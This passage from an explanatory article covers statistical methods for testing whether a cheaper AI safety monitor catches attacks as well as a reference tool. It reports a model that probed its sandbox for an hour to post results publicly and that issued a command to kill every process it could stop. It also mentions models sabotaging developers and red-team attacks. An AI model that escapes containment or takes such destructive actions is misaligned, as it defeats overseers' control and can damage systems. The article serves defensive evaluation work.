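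$$\frac{(1.645 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.04}{0.02^2} \approx 620$$

Other assumptions change the answer a great deal.

| Accepted loss | Disagreement | True difference | Positive cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 4% | None | 620 |
| 2 points | 10% | None | 1,550 |
| 5 points | 10% | None | 250 |
| 1 point | 4% | None | 2,470 |
| 2 points | 4% | Cheaper tool 1 point worse | 2,470 |

The tool in the last row really is 1 point worse. That is good enough by the developer's own standard, but proving it takes four times as many cases as for a tool that is exactly as good as the more expensive one. A pilot on about a hundred cases gives a rough estimate of the disagreement rate before the full test. The formula is unreliable when it implies only a handful of disagreements, and a statistician would then use an exact method.

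Running both tools on the same cases keeps these sample sizes manageable. If both tools had 90% recall and the developer tested them on separate sets of attacks, each set would need about 2,780 attacks.

False alarms need a separate test on harmless requests. With a margin of 0.1 percentage points and disagreement on 0.4% of harmless requests, the same formula gives about 25,000 requests. That many are usually easy to collect, since a busy service handles far more in an hour. If the results are independent, a tool with an 80% chance of passing each test has only about a 64% chance of passing both. Raising the chance on each test to 90% increases the number of attacks needed from 620 to about 860.

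### Choosing the cases

If 100 in every million requests are attacks, an operator would need to search more than six million requests to find 620 attacks. Most developers will therefore need other sources of examples. OpenAI evaluates its internal monitoring with recorded incidents, simulated attacks, audits of current traffic and red-teaming, in which people or models try to defeat the system. Each source has a different bias, and recorded incidents, for example, leave out incidents that nobody noticed.

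The labels have to come from a source other than the reference tool. If a case counts as an attack only when the reference tool flags it, that tool has perfect recall by definition, and whenever the cheaper tool correctly disagrees with it, the disagreement counts as an error.

Kramár and colleagues kept their training, validation and test prompts separate and chose each cut-off on the validation set. They also drew the test data from different sources, so they hadn't tuned any cut-off to the kind of data used for the final score. Long prompts, existing jailbreaks and automated red-teaming appeared only in the test set. A developer choosing between tools should follow the same procedure, and should set both tools to the same false positive rate on ordinary traffic before comparing recall.

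Two tools with equal recall can miss different attacks, so each important group of attacks needs its own limit. If only 20 of the 620 cases concern nerve agents, that is far too few to test a 2-point margin, so the developer has to read the individual misses.

### Reading the disagreements

The 620 cases in the example produce about 25 disagreements, few enough for one person to read in a day. That person should look for what the missed cases have in common, such as a language, an unusual length or a single attacker's style. Ten unrelated misses probably reflect the tool's ordinary error rate, but if all ten are in Portuguese, the tool has a weakness in that language that someone will find.

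When OpenAI tested new safeguards in 2026, it weighed misses by severity. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model trained for very long tasks had misbehaved during internal use. In one case, the model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it, so that it could post results to a public website. OpenAI paused access and added a monitor that reviews the whole session. When it replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the remaining misses to be low in severity.

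One of those misses was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on that machine. It timed out before it could run, so rating the miss by its outcome would make it trivial. But the monitor could miss the same command again when it works. It's safer to define severity before the test, based on what an action could have done. A developer can also decide to reject the replacement if it misses even one of the most severe cases that the reference tool catches, regardless of the averages.

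The replay was also an inexact comparison, because the model didn't always try the same thing the second time. Running both monitors on recorded transcripts solves that problem for detection, but recorded transcripts can't show what a model would do after a monitor interrupted it, so live replays are still useful for testing interventions.

Running both tools in parallel for a period gives the best evidence on current traffic. Both tools check every request, the service acts only on the reference tool's alarms, and reviewers label the disagreements. They can skip the cases on which the tools agree, because $b-c$ is the number of extra misses. If the tools disagree on 0.4% of harmless requests, a service with a million requests a day will produce about 4,000 harmless disagreements daily, along with perhaps four real attacks. Reviewers would therefore need an automated first check or a sample.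 They would still not see attacks that both tools miss.

### When a test finds no misses

Sometimes a tool catches every positive case. The true miss rate is then unlikely to be high, but it need not be zero. If the miss rate is $p$, the chance of no misses in $n$ independent cases is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives roughly

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand popularised it among doctors in a 1983 article, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* With no misses in 300 cases, the miss rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. With 30 cases the limit is about 10%, and with 3,000 it is 0.1%.

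The rule also gives a quick way to compare two tools. If the reference tool catches nothing that the cheaper one misses in 150 positive cases, the loss of recall is below about 2 percentage points. This works only for tools that nearly always agree. If two tools had equal recall but disagreed on 4% of positive cases, split evenly, the chance of getting this result would be only about one in twenty.

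Independence is the assumption that fails most often. A developer may learn little more from 300 rewordings of ten attacks than from ten cases, for which the limit is 26%. In Anthropic's red-teaming result, for example, the automated system never did worse than the best human in 24 combinations of eight questions and three classifiers. If all 24 were independent, the limit on its rate of doing worse would be about 12%. But if the classifiers tended to fail in similar ways, it is fairer to count only the eight questions, which raises the limit to about 31%.

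It is also easy to use the wrong count for $n$. Anthropic stopped routinely running a check of its training data because the check had found nothing beyond what existing reviews were catching. Here $n$ is the number of real problems present, not the number of documents checked. If the existing reviews had caught 30 problems, the extra check probably adds less than 10%, but if they had caught three, it could still be adding more than half. Anthropic gives no count, though it later reran the check and still found nothing new.

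The limit applies only to cases like those tested. A tool with no misses in 300 English requests may still miss requests in Thai. Attackers also deliberately choose cases unlike those a tool handles well, and Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence.

### When to test again

The clearest reason to retest is a new version of the monitored model. A probe or an SAE reads one model's activations, and the same direction may represent something different after further training. The test cases can also go out of date. OpenAI's earlier models gave up when they hit their sandbox's restrictions, so tests built from their behaviour included no case of a model spending an hour looking for a way out. OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured the new model's failures, and the company used those failures to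 write new evaluations.

A change in use is also a reason to retest the tool. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes different safeguards for research, internal use and public release. Passing a test on employees' coding sessions doesn't show that a tool will work on the public's questions. Other reasons include a new product or language, much longer inputs, a changed cut-off, a newly discovered type of attack and any serious incident that the tool missed.

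An operator could also keep the reference tool running on a random 1% of traffic. In the example, this sample would contain about one attack a day, so collecting 620 would take 20 months. That is too slow to detect a small loss of recall, but the sample can reveal a sudden collapse. Rerunning both tools every week on a fixed set of difficult cases would give a faster warning between full tests.

### Thresholds for four kinds of decision

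The figures below are illustrations, and a developer should replace them with its own costs.

| Use | Accepted loss of recall | Accepted rise in false alarms | What happens to the reference tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage of a monitor | 1 point | Up to double | Moves to the second stage |
| Sole monitor | 2 points, and none in the gravest class | 0.1 percentage points | Checks a sample |
| Audit aid | 10 to 15 points | Several times as many false leads | Stays available for important models |
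| Claim that a model is safe | None | Does not apply | Stays in use |

The recall requirement for a first-stage monitor can be strict because lowering the monitor's cut-off does little more than add work for the second stage. If the second stage has 95% recall on what it receives, losing 1 percentage point of recall at the first stage lowers overall recall by 0.95 points.

**A monitor used alone** has no second stage to correct its errors, so both limits have to be tight. If it is meant to prevent damage, only alarms that come before the harmful action should count as catches.

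**An audit aid** can be much worse than the reference tool, provided the auditor has other ways to find problems. The margin also has to be wide, because there are too few test behaviours to demonstrate a narrow one. Each hidden behaviour should count as one observation, since repeated runs on the same behaviour aren't independent. If two tools disagreed on 20% of AuditBench's 14 behaviours, the test could support a margin no narrower than about 30 points. A 10-point margin would require roughly 120 behaviours.

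**A claim that a model is safe** requires the most accurate tool. Even if a tool found all 14 behaviours, far better than any tool has done, its miss rate could still be as high as 19%, by the exact small-sample version of the rule of three. At that miss rate, a clean result would lower an auditor's initial 10% suspicion of a hidden tendency to about 2%, assuming that real tendencies resemble planted ones. Lowering it to 0.1% would require 99% recall, which would take about 300 independent behaviours without a miss to demonstrate.

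This is why developers base such claims on several kinds of evidence. In its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic says it does not believe the model has dangerous coherent goals, and lists alignment assessments, monitoring and security controls among its mitigations. It would be a mistake to remove an expensive tool from that list because a cheaper one also found nothing, since two tools with poor recall will often both find nothing.

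### When serious cases are too few

Someone could object that this approach works for common attacks but fails for the rare cases that matter. The formulas assume many independent cases drawn from the same population as future ones. There may be only five known cases of a model trying to sabotage its developer, each different from the others and probably from the next, so a precise margin could give false comfort.

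The objection is right about the gravest harms, and no choice of formula solves that problem. But it applies equally to the reference tool and to expert judgement. The arithmetic can still show how little a small sample supports. After five cases without a miss, the upper limit on the miss rate is 45%, which is useful to know before calling the tool reliable.

A non-inferiority test treats the cheaper tool as too much worse until the data show otherwise, so the tool fails when there are too few cases, and the developer keeps paying for the old one. That is usually the right result for the most serious decisions. The developer can still use the cheaper tool alongside the old one and save money on common cases, where 620 examples can be collected.

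For rare harms, a developer learns more by searching for failures than by sampling. A red team that spends a week trying to get one nerve-agent request past each tool is testing the worst case it can find, not the average. If it gets past the cheaper tool in an hour but needs four days to get past the reference tool, the developer has a strong reason not to switch, even with only two cases. If it gets past neither, that is much weaker evidence, because the result depends on the red team's skill. OpenAI accepts that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, and it pairs testing with limited release, close monitoring and the ability to withdraw a model.
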